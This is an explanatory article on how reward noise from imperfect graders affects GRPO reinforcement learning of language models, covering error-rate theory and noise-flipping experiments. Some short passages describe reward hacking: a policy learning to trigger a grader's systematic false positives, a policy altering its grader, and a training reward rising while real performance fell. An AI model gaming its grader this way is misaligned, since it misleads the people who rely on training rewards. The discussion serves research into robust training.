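# How Much Reward Noise Reinforcement Learning on Language Models Can Tolerate

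## How a grader's verdict becomes a training update

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a rule that compares the final answer with an answer key, a suite of tests that runs a program the model has written, or a second language model that evaluates the answer. All of these graders fail to reward some right answers and reward some wrong ones, and researchers call these errors reward noise. Accurate grading is expensive, and in many subjects nobody has it, so it matters in practice how much reward noise a model can tolerate and still improve.

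Much of the research uses the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and made it widely known with the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### The training loop

For each question, the training program has the model, called the policy, write a group of answers, which differ because sampling is partly random. The grader gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to calculate the answer's advantage. It then changes the model's parameters slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round samples from the changed model. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, while the earlier *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

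For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The basic update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that answer's log-probability (the direction in which the parameters must move to make the answer more likely) and averages over the group. Every token of an answer, meaning every word or word fragment, carries the same advantage. One verdict on the final line therefore strengthens or weakens the whole text, sound steps and unsound ones together.

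Take eight answers, two of them right, and a grader that makes no mistake. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This is the population standard deviation, the convention of Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*; the sample version gives +1.62 and −0.54.) A single mistake by the grader changes the advantage of every answer in the group:

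| Grading | Advantage of the right answers | Advantage of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| One wrong answer accepted | +1.29 each | +1.29 for the accepted one, −0.77 for the other five |
| One right answer rejected | +2.65 for the accepted one, −0.38 for the rejected one | −0.38 each |

The accepted wrong answer gets the same upward push as the right ones because the formula uses only the rewards. A third of the group's upward push now makes a mistake more likely. If the grader instead rejects one of the two right answers, that answer is pushed down along with the six wrong ones, and the remaining right answer is pushed up more than it would be under correct grading. If the two right answers used different methods, the update encourages one method and discourages the other for no good reason.

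We can compare the two errors by subtracting the average advantage of the truly wrong answers from that of the truly right ones. The gap is 2.31 with correct grading, 1.72 after the false acceptance and 1.51 after the false rejection. The false rejection shrinks the gap more only because this group has few right answers. It affects one of the two right answers, while the false acceptance affects one of the six wrong ones.

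### Groups in which all rewards agree

If all eight rewards are equal, whether the answers were all right or all wrong, each reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick prove that when k of the G answers in a group earn the reward, the update is a contrast between accepted and rejected answers multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. That factor is 0.43 for two of eight, peaks at 0.5 for an even split, and is zero for a unanimous group. They calculate that 44% of the problems in Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with solve rates recorded for a small Llama model, would give no update at a group size of eight.

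A grader's mistake can produce an update from a group that should have been unanimous. If a question is too hard and all eight answers are wrong, correct grading leaves the model unchanged. But if the grader accepts one of the eight, that answer gets +2.65, more than a right answer earns in the clean example, and the group has no right answer to offset it. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers independently will accept at least one in 57% of such groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, which saves effort. But it filters by the grader's verdicts, so it keeps an all-wrong group in which the grader accepted one answer.

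Some of this depends on the division by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and the clean example then gives advantages of +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division enlarges advantages on questions where nearly all answers agree, and that removing it gives less weight to questions with only a few right answers, which may be the ones worth learning from. Noise is a reason to remove the division, because it enlarges the advantage of a lone false acceptance as much as that of a lone success.

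### Measuring a grader's errors

Two rates describe how often a grader errs. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that tosses a coin or accepts every answer. If J is negative, the grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. If an experimenter flips 40% of all rewards at random, both error rates are 0.4 and J is 0.2.

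*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is why J sets the speed of learning in the paper's theory. In the worked example, the grader accepts one wrong answer in six, so J is 0.83 within the group. Dividing that by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives the gap of 1.72 found above.

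Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates. On questions that the policy solves 5% of the time, a grader that rejects everything is 95% accurate and useless. Nor does a high J guarantee that most rewards go to right answers. On the same questions, a grader with an FPR of 10% and no false negatives has J = 0.9, yet about two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. (AUC, another common measure, is the probability that the grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.)

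Real graders differ in whether they more often reject right answers or accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

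### Where the errors come from, and what form they take

The answer key may be wrong. PRM800K is a set of human verdicts on the steps of mathematical solutions. Trained annotators labeled it carefully, but about 20% of the labels are incorrect, according to *DeepSeekMath*. The paper adds that existing algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable, and it lists robustness to noisy rewards as future work.

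Even when the key is correct, the program still has to find the final answer in the text and match it to the key. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the key. *DAPO* avoided much of this problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer was an integer. It also found that the length limit added noise, because its baseline penalized any answer that ran past the limit, even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving all overlong answers out of the update raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

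A test suite covers only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass. A judge may respond to surface features, and Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. They also note that errors can enter when the policy has enough access to alter the grader or its surroundings.

The form of an error matters as well as its origin. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the question or the answer, such as a format, a language or an opening phrase, so it recurs when that feature appears. A systematic error is exploitable if it is a false positive whose trigger the policy can learn to produce. Training can then increase the grader's error rate, because the policy writes more of the answers that the grader gets wrong.

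Errors also differ in how many verdicts a single mistake affects, so "40% noise" can describe quite different treatments. An experimenter may draw a fresh error for each answer, so that one group contains both true and false verdicts, or may use one draw to invert a whole group. In the example, inverting all eight verdicts gives the wrong answers +0.58 each and the right ones −1.73 each, which is the clean update with its sign reversed. Inverting 40% of groups therefore produces 40 reversed updates for every 60 correct ones. An error may also be tied to a question, as with a wrong answer key, so that it recurs whenever the question does and repetition does not average it out. Usually no sampled answer matches the wrong key, so the whole group scores zero and the question provides no training signal. A wrong key is harmful when it matches a mistake the policy tends to make.

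### Clipping and the KL penalty

Practical versions of GRPO limit how far the policy can move by clipping each token's contribution to the update. The program divides a token's new probability by its old one, and once that ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that the advantage favors, the token stops contributing. *DAPO* gives an example with the common setting ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a bound of 1.08, which is higher than any probability can go. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so *DAPO* raises ε to 0.28 for the upper limit. The first stage of training for *DeepSeek-R1* used ε = 10, a very loose limit.

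Clipping limits how much one mistaken verdict can change the model in a single round, but it offers little protection against an error that recurs every round. Rad and colleagues find that when steps are small, clipping leaves the average direction of training unchanged.

The KL penalty discourages the whole policy from drifting away from a reference model, normally the model before training. It subtracts from the objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. The multiple was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

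In the theory of Rad and colleagues, training with a KL penalty settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model. The penalty therefore prevents a misleading grader from making the policy collapse completely. But it also limits what the policy can gain from a noisy grader with a positive J. Such a grader pulls less strongly than a clean one, so the policy settles closer to where it began, and longer training does not bring it to the level a clean grader would reach.

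### What it means to tolerate noise

Researchers who write that training tolerates noise may mean that noise only slows it, so the model needs more computing to reach the accuracy it would have reached with clean rewards. They may instead mean that the model improves but stops at a lower accuracy that further training cannot raise. Noise that leaves the model worse than it began is not tolerable under any definition.

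When training stops after a fixed number of steps, it can be hard to tell whether a noisy grader slowed learning or lowered the accuracy the model would eventually reach. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems for 1,410 steps, starting from an accuracy of about 12.8%. Accuracy rose to 20.8% with clean rewards and to 18.6% with a grader that had an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%. They leave open whether longer training would have closed the 2.2-point gap, and the experiment can't settle it. A grader with a J of −0.1 reduced accuracy to 0.16%, well below the starting point, so it clearly did more than slow learning.

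Those figures are pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 81%. One measure can change without the other. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the most common of several answers right more often but did not raise pass@k, which suggests that the model became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Reward noise could likewise harm one measure without harming the other.

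None of this is visible in the training reward, which is the reward the grader gives. The true reward is what a correct grader would have given, and it has to be measured separately, with a more trustworthy grader and preferably on questions outside the training set. Even purely random errors distort the training reward. The share of answers that the grader accepts equals FPR + J × accuracy, so with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, a model that is always right scores 90% and one that is always wrong scores 20%. The training reward still rises with accuracy in that case, but with systematic errors it may not. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that during training with a learned model of helpfulness as the grader, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The team then limited rewards of this type to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Gupta and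 Joshi recommend recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward throughout training.

Published results conflict on how much noise is too much. Rad and colleagues argue that noise mainly slows training as long as the grader's J is above zero. An experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi seems to support this. A Qwen model trained with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But in another study from the same survey, training on wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes led to losses at every noise level tested, from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 points at 100%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) argues against looking for a single threshold, because in its experiments the pattern of the errors determined the outcome, and neither the overall error rate nor J predicted it well. Other experiments raise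 doubts about how much improvement depends on accurate rewards. In these, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones.

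## The theory that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends

The most optimistic account of noise tolerance is *Rate or Fate?*, which Rad and colleagues posted in January 2026 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML later that year. They argue that if a grader's errors are random, and it accepts right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones, training reaches the same result as it would with perfect grading, and noise only changes how long that takes. If they are right, the threshold that matters is J = 0, and more computing can make up for a poor grader above it.

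### Earlier work on wrong rewards

No theory can show that every kind of error merely slows learning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one in any way that depends on the agent's situation. For any world the agent might be in, the paper constructs a second world where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. A policy that gets a high true reward in one world therefore gets a low one in the other, and the agent cannot learn from experience which world it is in. So every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least half as large as the worst policy's. To learn anything, the agent needs some assumption about how the errors arise.

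Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assumed that errors occur at fixed rates whatever the situation. For rewards of 0 and 1, four probabilities then describe the grader completely, and the determinant of the 2 × 2 table that holds them is

(1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) − FPR × FNR = 1 − FPR − FNR = J

If J is not zero and the error rates are known, rescaling the observed rewards makes them correct on average. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, converges to the best policy with these rescaled rewards. It needs more samples, by a factor of at most about 1/J², which is roughly 2 at J = 0.7 and 25 at J = 0.2. Rad and colleagues study what happens in GRPO when the rewards are not corrected.

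### Why the advantage gap is J/σ

Take a single question, and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The grader accepts right answers at a rate of 1 − FNR and wrong ones at a rate of FPR, so the average reward is

q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR = (1 − FNR) − Jp

A reward that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are close to q and σ, which gives the expected advantage of each kind of answer:

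right answers: ((1 − FNR) − q)/σ = Jp/σ

wrong answers: (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The difference between the two is J/σ. The two error rates no longer appear separately in the numerator because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If a grader adds the same amount to every answer's reward, the mean rises by that amount, and subtracting the mean removes it.

### From the gap to a law of motion

To turn this into a prediction about training, Rad and colleagues let a single parameter z control the policy's behavior on the question, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z makes wrong answers more likely. GRPO changes z by the advantage of each sampled answer times the gradient of its log-probability, which is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the average push on z:

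p(1 − p) × (−J(1 − p)/σ) + (1 − p)(−p) × (Jp/σ) = −(J/σ) p(1 − p)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor enters again. With η as the learning rate and t counting updates, the result is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Apart from J, every quantity on the right is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The sign of J therefore fixes the direction:

- If J > 0, p falls toward 0 and the policy ends up always right.
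- If J = 0, the average update is zero. Accuracy drifts with the luck of sampling but has no tendency to improve.
- If J < 0, p rises toward 1 and training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

The standard deviation and p affect only the speed of learning. With clean rewards, learning is fastest on questions the policy gets right half the time, and it almost stops on questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

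Rad and colleagues extend the equation to a policy that has several right methods and several kinds of mistake. This adds a positive factor, so the direction of learning still depends only on J. But even with a perfect grader, the right method that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other right methods, so a policy that is accurate at the end of training may have lost some of its variety.

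### How much slower

Suppose the policy is right half the time. With clean rewards, σ is 0.5, the gap is 2, and p falls at a rate of 0.125η. A grader with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2 has J = 0.7 and σ = 0.497, so the gap is 1.41 and learning runs at 70% of the clean speed. Flipping 40% of rewards at random gives J = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, so learning runs at 20% of the clean speed.

Rad and colleagues summarize the cost as a factor of 1/J, so that a grader with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. This is about right in the middle of the range but too hopeful later on, as their own analysis of the final stage of training implies. With clean rewards, σ shrinks as the policy masters a question, which enlarges the advantage gap and partly offsets the slowdown. The remaining error then falls in proportion to 1/t². If the grader has any false negatives, σ stays well above zero and the error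 falls only as 1/t. Solving the equation for a policy that starts at 50% shows how the bill grows with the accuracy required:

| Grader | J | Speed at 50% accuracy | Steps to reach 90% | Steps to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2 | 0.7 | 70% | 1.7 times as many | 3.3 times as many |
| 40% of rewards flipped | 0.2 | 20% | 6.2 times as many | 13.5 times as many |

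### The experiments on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems, with 594 for validation. They ran each answer against the tests, then flipped the verdict at chosen rates, independently for each answer. They sampled answers in groups of eight, used no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times.

The last column of the table gives a rough prediction to compare with the results. The formula J/σ assumes a large group, but in groups of eight, all the answers often get the same reward, which produces no update. With this correction, the expected gap is J times the average standard deviation within a group, divided by q(1 − q). The prediction uses the starting accuracy of about 12.8% and treats every problem as equally hard.

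| FPR | FNR | J | Pass@1 after training | Change as a share of the clean gain | Predicted initial speed as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 72% | 61% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −158% | −8% |

For the graders with a positive J, the theory gets the order right and comes fairly close on size, which is impressive for an equation with one variable. At J = 0 the model barely moved. (A positive result at J = 0 need not contradict the theory if something else in the reward is informative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for instance, penalties for bad formatting continued to teach the model when half of the test verdicts were flipped.)

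When J is below zero, the equation correctly predicts that the policy will get worse, but not how fast. A grader with J = −0.1 should pull the policy down at no more than about a tenth of the speed at which a clean grader pulls it up. Instead the model lost more than the clean run gained. Rad and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the policy may have written longer answers as it got worse, and the training program gave a reward of zero to any answer that ran past the length limit. That would add false negatives and push J further below −0.1. If so, the grader's error rates changed during training because the policy changed, and a J measured at the start would have understated the danger.

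The results for the two graders with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems, and false positives do more damage. The low starting accuracy explains this better than the 1/t² and 1/t rates above, which Rad and colleagues connect it to. By those rates, training should finish faster with the grader that makes only false positives. When seven answers in eight are wrong, a high FPR rewards many wrong answers and σ is 0.44, while a high FNR affects only the few right answers and σ is 0.19. For the same J, a larger σ means a smaller gap. By the same formula, the two graders are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that false negatives do more damage.

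So the advice in *Rate or Fate?* to treat false positives as especially dangerous should hold mainly for policies that are usually wrong. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with three runs per setting. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. Benchmark accuracy is not the same as accuracy on the training questions, so these results don't show which side of the crossover the model was on.

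### What the theory assumes

The equation describes one question at a time, so J has to be positive for each question, not just on average over the training set. If a checker judges most questions perfectly but rejects every right answer to some of them, its overall J may be high while J on the affected questions is zero, and more training will not help on those questions. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that Rad and colleagues, like three related studies, treat errors as independent. Real errors seem to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although some of this may only reflect the question's difficulty. The theory does not cover systematic errors, and in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* J predicted their effects poorly.

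Natural errors do not always contradict the prediction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained on programming problems whose real test suites passed some faulty programs but still separated right from wrong on average, so J was well above zero. The share of rewarded mistakes fell in one of its three groups of runs, as the theory predicts, and stayed flat in the other two, even after a continuation to twice the original length. Under the theory, the mistakes should eventually disappear, but the flat runs do not show whether they would have done so slowly or persisted.

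The policy must also produce a right answer sometimes. At p = 1 there are no right answers to reinforce, so the equation gives no movement for any value of J. In practice, a very small chance of success is nearly as bad. If a policy solves a problem one time in a thousand, more than 99% of its groups of eight attempts contain no right answer.

The derivation also replaces random updates with their average. Rad and colleagues estimate that the fluctuations around this average shrink with the square root of the group size. As J falls, the useful part of the update shrinks but the fluctuations do not. At J = 0.2, it therefore takes about 25 times as many samples to identify the right direction as reliably as with clean rewards, which matches the 1/J² factor that Wang and colleagues found for Q-learning. The average speed understates how many more samples a noisy grader requires.

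Finally, a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a bad update on one question can damage its answers to others. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, although J was 0.4. The equation does not predict this collapse, and the shared parameters may be relevant to it.

### With a KL penalty, the end point depends on J

The promise of an unchanged end point also requires that nothing holds the policy back. Rad and colleagues show what a KL penalty does by adding a second force to the equation. Write L(p) for log(p/(1 − p)), p_ref for the reference model's share of wrong answers and β for the strength of the penalty. The added term is −βp(1 − p)(L(p) − L(p_ref)), which pulls p back toward p_ref. Training comes to rest where the two forces cancel:

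L(p_ref) − L(p) = (η/β)(J/σ) p(1 − p)

The left side measures how far the policy has improved on the reference model, and J multiplies the right side. The equation has exactly one solution, and the policy reaches it from any starting point between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the reference model is right half the time and β is chosen so that clean rewards bring the policy to 80%. The grader with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2 then brings it to 73%, and 40% random flips bring it to 58%. A weaker penalty raises these figures. Multiplying β by 0.7 raises the 73% to about 78%. Someone training with a noisy grader and a KL penalty therefore has a reason to loosen the penalty, though a looser penalty gives less protection if J turns out to be negative.

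### Does more computing close the gap?

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether compute can substitute for accurate grading. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They varied the grader's false positive and false negative rates separately from 0 to 50% and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers per question, for 108 combinations per model. They always evaluated the models with the exact checker.

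Sampling more answers per question improved accuracy at every noise level, but models trained with noisy rewards remained less accurate than those trained with clean ones. In a curve fitted to the larger model's results, accuracy rises by about 3.4 points each time the number of answers per question doubles. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that computing and grader quality are not interchangeable.

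The fitted curve cannot support that conclusion. It adds separate terms for noise and group size, with no term combining them, so it would show the same gap at every group size whatever the data looked like. It also fits poorly where noise is low, predicting that 20% false positives together with 20% false negatives would beat clean rewards by 7 points, which is hard to believe. The evidence for a lasting gap has to come from the measured accuracies, and there was only one run per combination.

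Results were more favorable in a smaller set of runs with equal error rates and up to 64 answers per question. The larger model did better with 64 answers and 30% flips than with 4 answers and clean rewards, and the same was true of the smaller model even with 40% flips. Sampling sixteen times as many answers could therefore offset a good deal of noise, at least when compared with a weak baseline. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also saw the larger model level off at large group sizes when errors were rare, and they suspect it had reached the limit of its capacity. If so, noisy runs would have room to catch up.

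They also report that false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of the result on code. The theory allows for this, since the fitted curve puts the larger model's accuracy between 61% and 68% with clean rewards, above the point where false negatives become more harmful. But the two errors have almost the same effect on the curve. With no false positives, the curve even predicts that accuracy will rise until the FNR reaches 27%, so the difference is too weak to matter much.

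The study fairly tests the statement in *Rate or Fate?* that more rollouts or more steps would speed progress toward the same end point. It is a less fair test of the paper's equation, in which t counts updates, because a larger group of rollouts does not add updates. Each model made a single pass through the data, because the training reward had flattened well before the end. The runs also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and the theory predicts that under such a penalty noisy runs will level off below clean ones. The penalty may or may not have been strong enough to account for the gap. Finding out would require removing it and training for many more updates. The code experiments had no penalty, but they were too short to settle the question.

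## Experiments that flip a share of the rewards

Rad and colleagues and Mitsuhashi and colleagues flipped a share of a reliable grader's verdicts while training small models, and both teams found clear drops in performance. Two other teams used larger models and found much smaller drops. Flipping 40% of the rewards lowered one team's score by about four points, and flipping 20% lowered the other's by less than one. These two results are the main experimental evidence that an inaccurate grader can be good enough.

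### Mathematics with 40% of the rewards flipped

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a pool of 57,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a rule scored each one by comparing its final answer with the key. The researchers then inverted the rewards of all four answers for a random share of the problems, and varied that share from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points.

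The model began at about 5% on MATH-500. Within 150 steps it peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. With fewer flips, it learned about as fast as with clean rewards and ended with a similar score. Scores on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed the same trend but varied more. The run with 20% flips peaked above the clean one there, probably by chance. Lv and colleagues describe the result at 50% as a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi read it as a failure to learn, which is what the J theory predicts.

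With 40% of rewards flipped, J is 0.2, so under that theory learning should run at roughly a fifth of the clean speed. Yet the model made about 95% of the clean gain in the same number of steps. A second experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why. They collected 40 phrases, such as "First I need to" and "We know that", that appeared often in the answers of a model trained with clean rewards. They then trained a fresh model with a reward of 0.025 for each phrase, minus a penalty for repetition, and never checked whether an answer was right. This model peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500. Its score later fell because it kept revisiting its own reasoning until it hit the length limit without giving an answer.

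Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason before reinforcement learning, and that this training mostly brought out habits that lead to right answers. On this view, rewarding a wrong answer does limited harm, since much of the reasoning in it may be sound.

The phrase experiment also changes what the 72% means. If a reward that ignores correctness can reach 70.2%, then checking the answers added only 5.6 points, and the run with 40% flips kept 1.8 of them, or about a third. Measured from the starting score of 5%, the noise seems to cost almost nothing. Measured from 70%, it costs most of what correct grading had to offer. The calculation is rough, because it compares best checkpoints that differ by a few points on 500 problems, and because the phrases came from a model that had itself trained on correct rewards, so they may carry some information about which answers are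 right. But the 5% is clearly a poor baseline. (Some Qwen models improve even on purely random rewards, which raises the same problem.)

Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated having 40% of its rewards flipped, though it learned more slowly than the 7B model. Even with clean rewards, Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning.

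The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), may have contributed. PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, instead of with the group's average. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong and a flip raises all four rewards to 1. GRPO would give each answer an advantage of zero because the rewards are equal, but PPO's critic can't predict the flip, so all four wrong answers get a positive advantage. A model that usually fails will receive many such updates.

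### Code with whole groups flipped

In the revised version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye ran the experiment on code with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three unit tests each, and sampled 16 answers per problem. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed, or −0.25 if it contained no code block.

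The verdicts on one problem form a grid, with a row for each answer and a column for each test. Plesner and colleagues corrupted this grid in four ways, each with probability p:

- They flipped each cell separately.
- They flipped whole rows, which inverts every verdict on one answer.
- They flipped whole columns, which inverts one test's verdict on all 16 answers.
- They flipped the entire grid, which inverts every verdict in the group.

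In all four cases, a single test verdict has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of p. The main experiment flipped entire grids. The score in the table is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, minus any format penalties, across two evaluations near the end of training. The model started at 48.7.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Difference from clean, with 95% interval |
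|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 89.0 | |
| 5% | 3 | 88.2 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 88.5 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 87.6 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Up to 20%, the measured loss is smaller than the value of a single validation problem. But the intervals are wide, and at 20% they allow a loss of almost three points. They also cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so they leave out the uncertainty that a new set of problems would add. Plesner and colleagues warn that the results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. (Several papers cite their first version for a tolerance of 15%.)

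With 40% of the rewards flipped, the best pass@1, which here requires a program to pass all three tests, fell from 81.4% to 75.6%. That drop is too large to be chance, but the best pass@16 stayed at 89.4%. This suggests that the model could still find as many solutions but produced them less reliably, though each side of the comparison had only two runs. With 50% flipped, the runs differed enormously and on average ended below the starting score.

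Plesner and colleagues also trained GLM4 9B, which scored 89.5 at the last common evaluation with 10% of groups flipped and 88.4 with clean rewards, with three runs of each. Llama 3.1 8B peaked between 64.3 and 67.8 at the noise rates they tried, compared with 65.8 for clean rewards, but it lost much of its gain later in training even without noise. They also trained Qwen3 8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on 198 harder ones. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% flips and 60.3% with 30% flips. These were single runs with a different variant of the algorithm, and the three trained models' scores differ by less than one question. Noisy training can therefore help outside code, but this test is too small to detect a modest loss.

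### Why flipping a whole group does little harm

Take a group whose rewards rᵢ lie between 0 and 1, with mean m and standard deviation s. A whole-group flip replaces each rᵢ with 1 − rᵢ. The mean becomes 1 − m, and the standard deviation stays the same because the flip only mirrors the rewards. The new advantage is therefore

A′ᵢ = ((1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m)) / s = −(rᵢ − m) / s = −Aᵢ

The flip happens with probability p, so the expected advantage is

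E[A′ᵢ] = (1 − p)Aᵢ + p(−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p)Aᵢ

When both error rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p. The average update keeps the right direction as long as p is below 50%, but it shrinks to 60% of its clean size when p is 20% and to 20% of its clean size when p is 40%.

Repetition also helps offset the flips. In 260 steps of 48 problems, each of the 374 training problems comes up about 33 times, and each time the program decides again whether to flip the rewards. A typical problem gives about 27 correct updates and 7 reversed ones with 20% flips, and about 20 and 13 with 40% flips. The clean runs had levelled off by the end, so a moderately slower run had time to catch up.

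The formula explains the direction of learning better than its speed. It assumes that every answer contains code, because the noise did not change the format penalty, and that no token has reached its clipping limit. Beyond that limit, correct and reversed updates no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder pushes the token's probability back toward the permitted range. The optimizer, Adam, also rescales updates based on recent gradients, so a gradient 60% as large does not necessarily produce a step 60% as large.

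In a second sweep, Plesner and colleagues drew the two kinds of error separately for each group. With probability FNR, every pass in the group became a fail, and with probability FPR, every fail became a pass. If both happen, the advantages reverse. If only one happens, all the rewards become equal and the group gives no update. With an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, 47.5% of groups give the correct update, 2.5% a reversed one and 50% none. The model's best score in that setting was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for clean rewards, so discarding half the groups barely lowered the score.

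Swapping the two rates in this design leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the design cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Two settings with swapped rates are in effect repeats of each other, yet their best scores differ by up to 2.6 points. Any difference of that size between single runs in this setup may therefore be due to chance.

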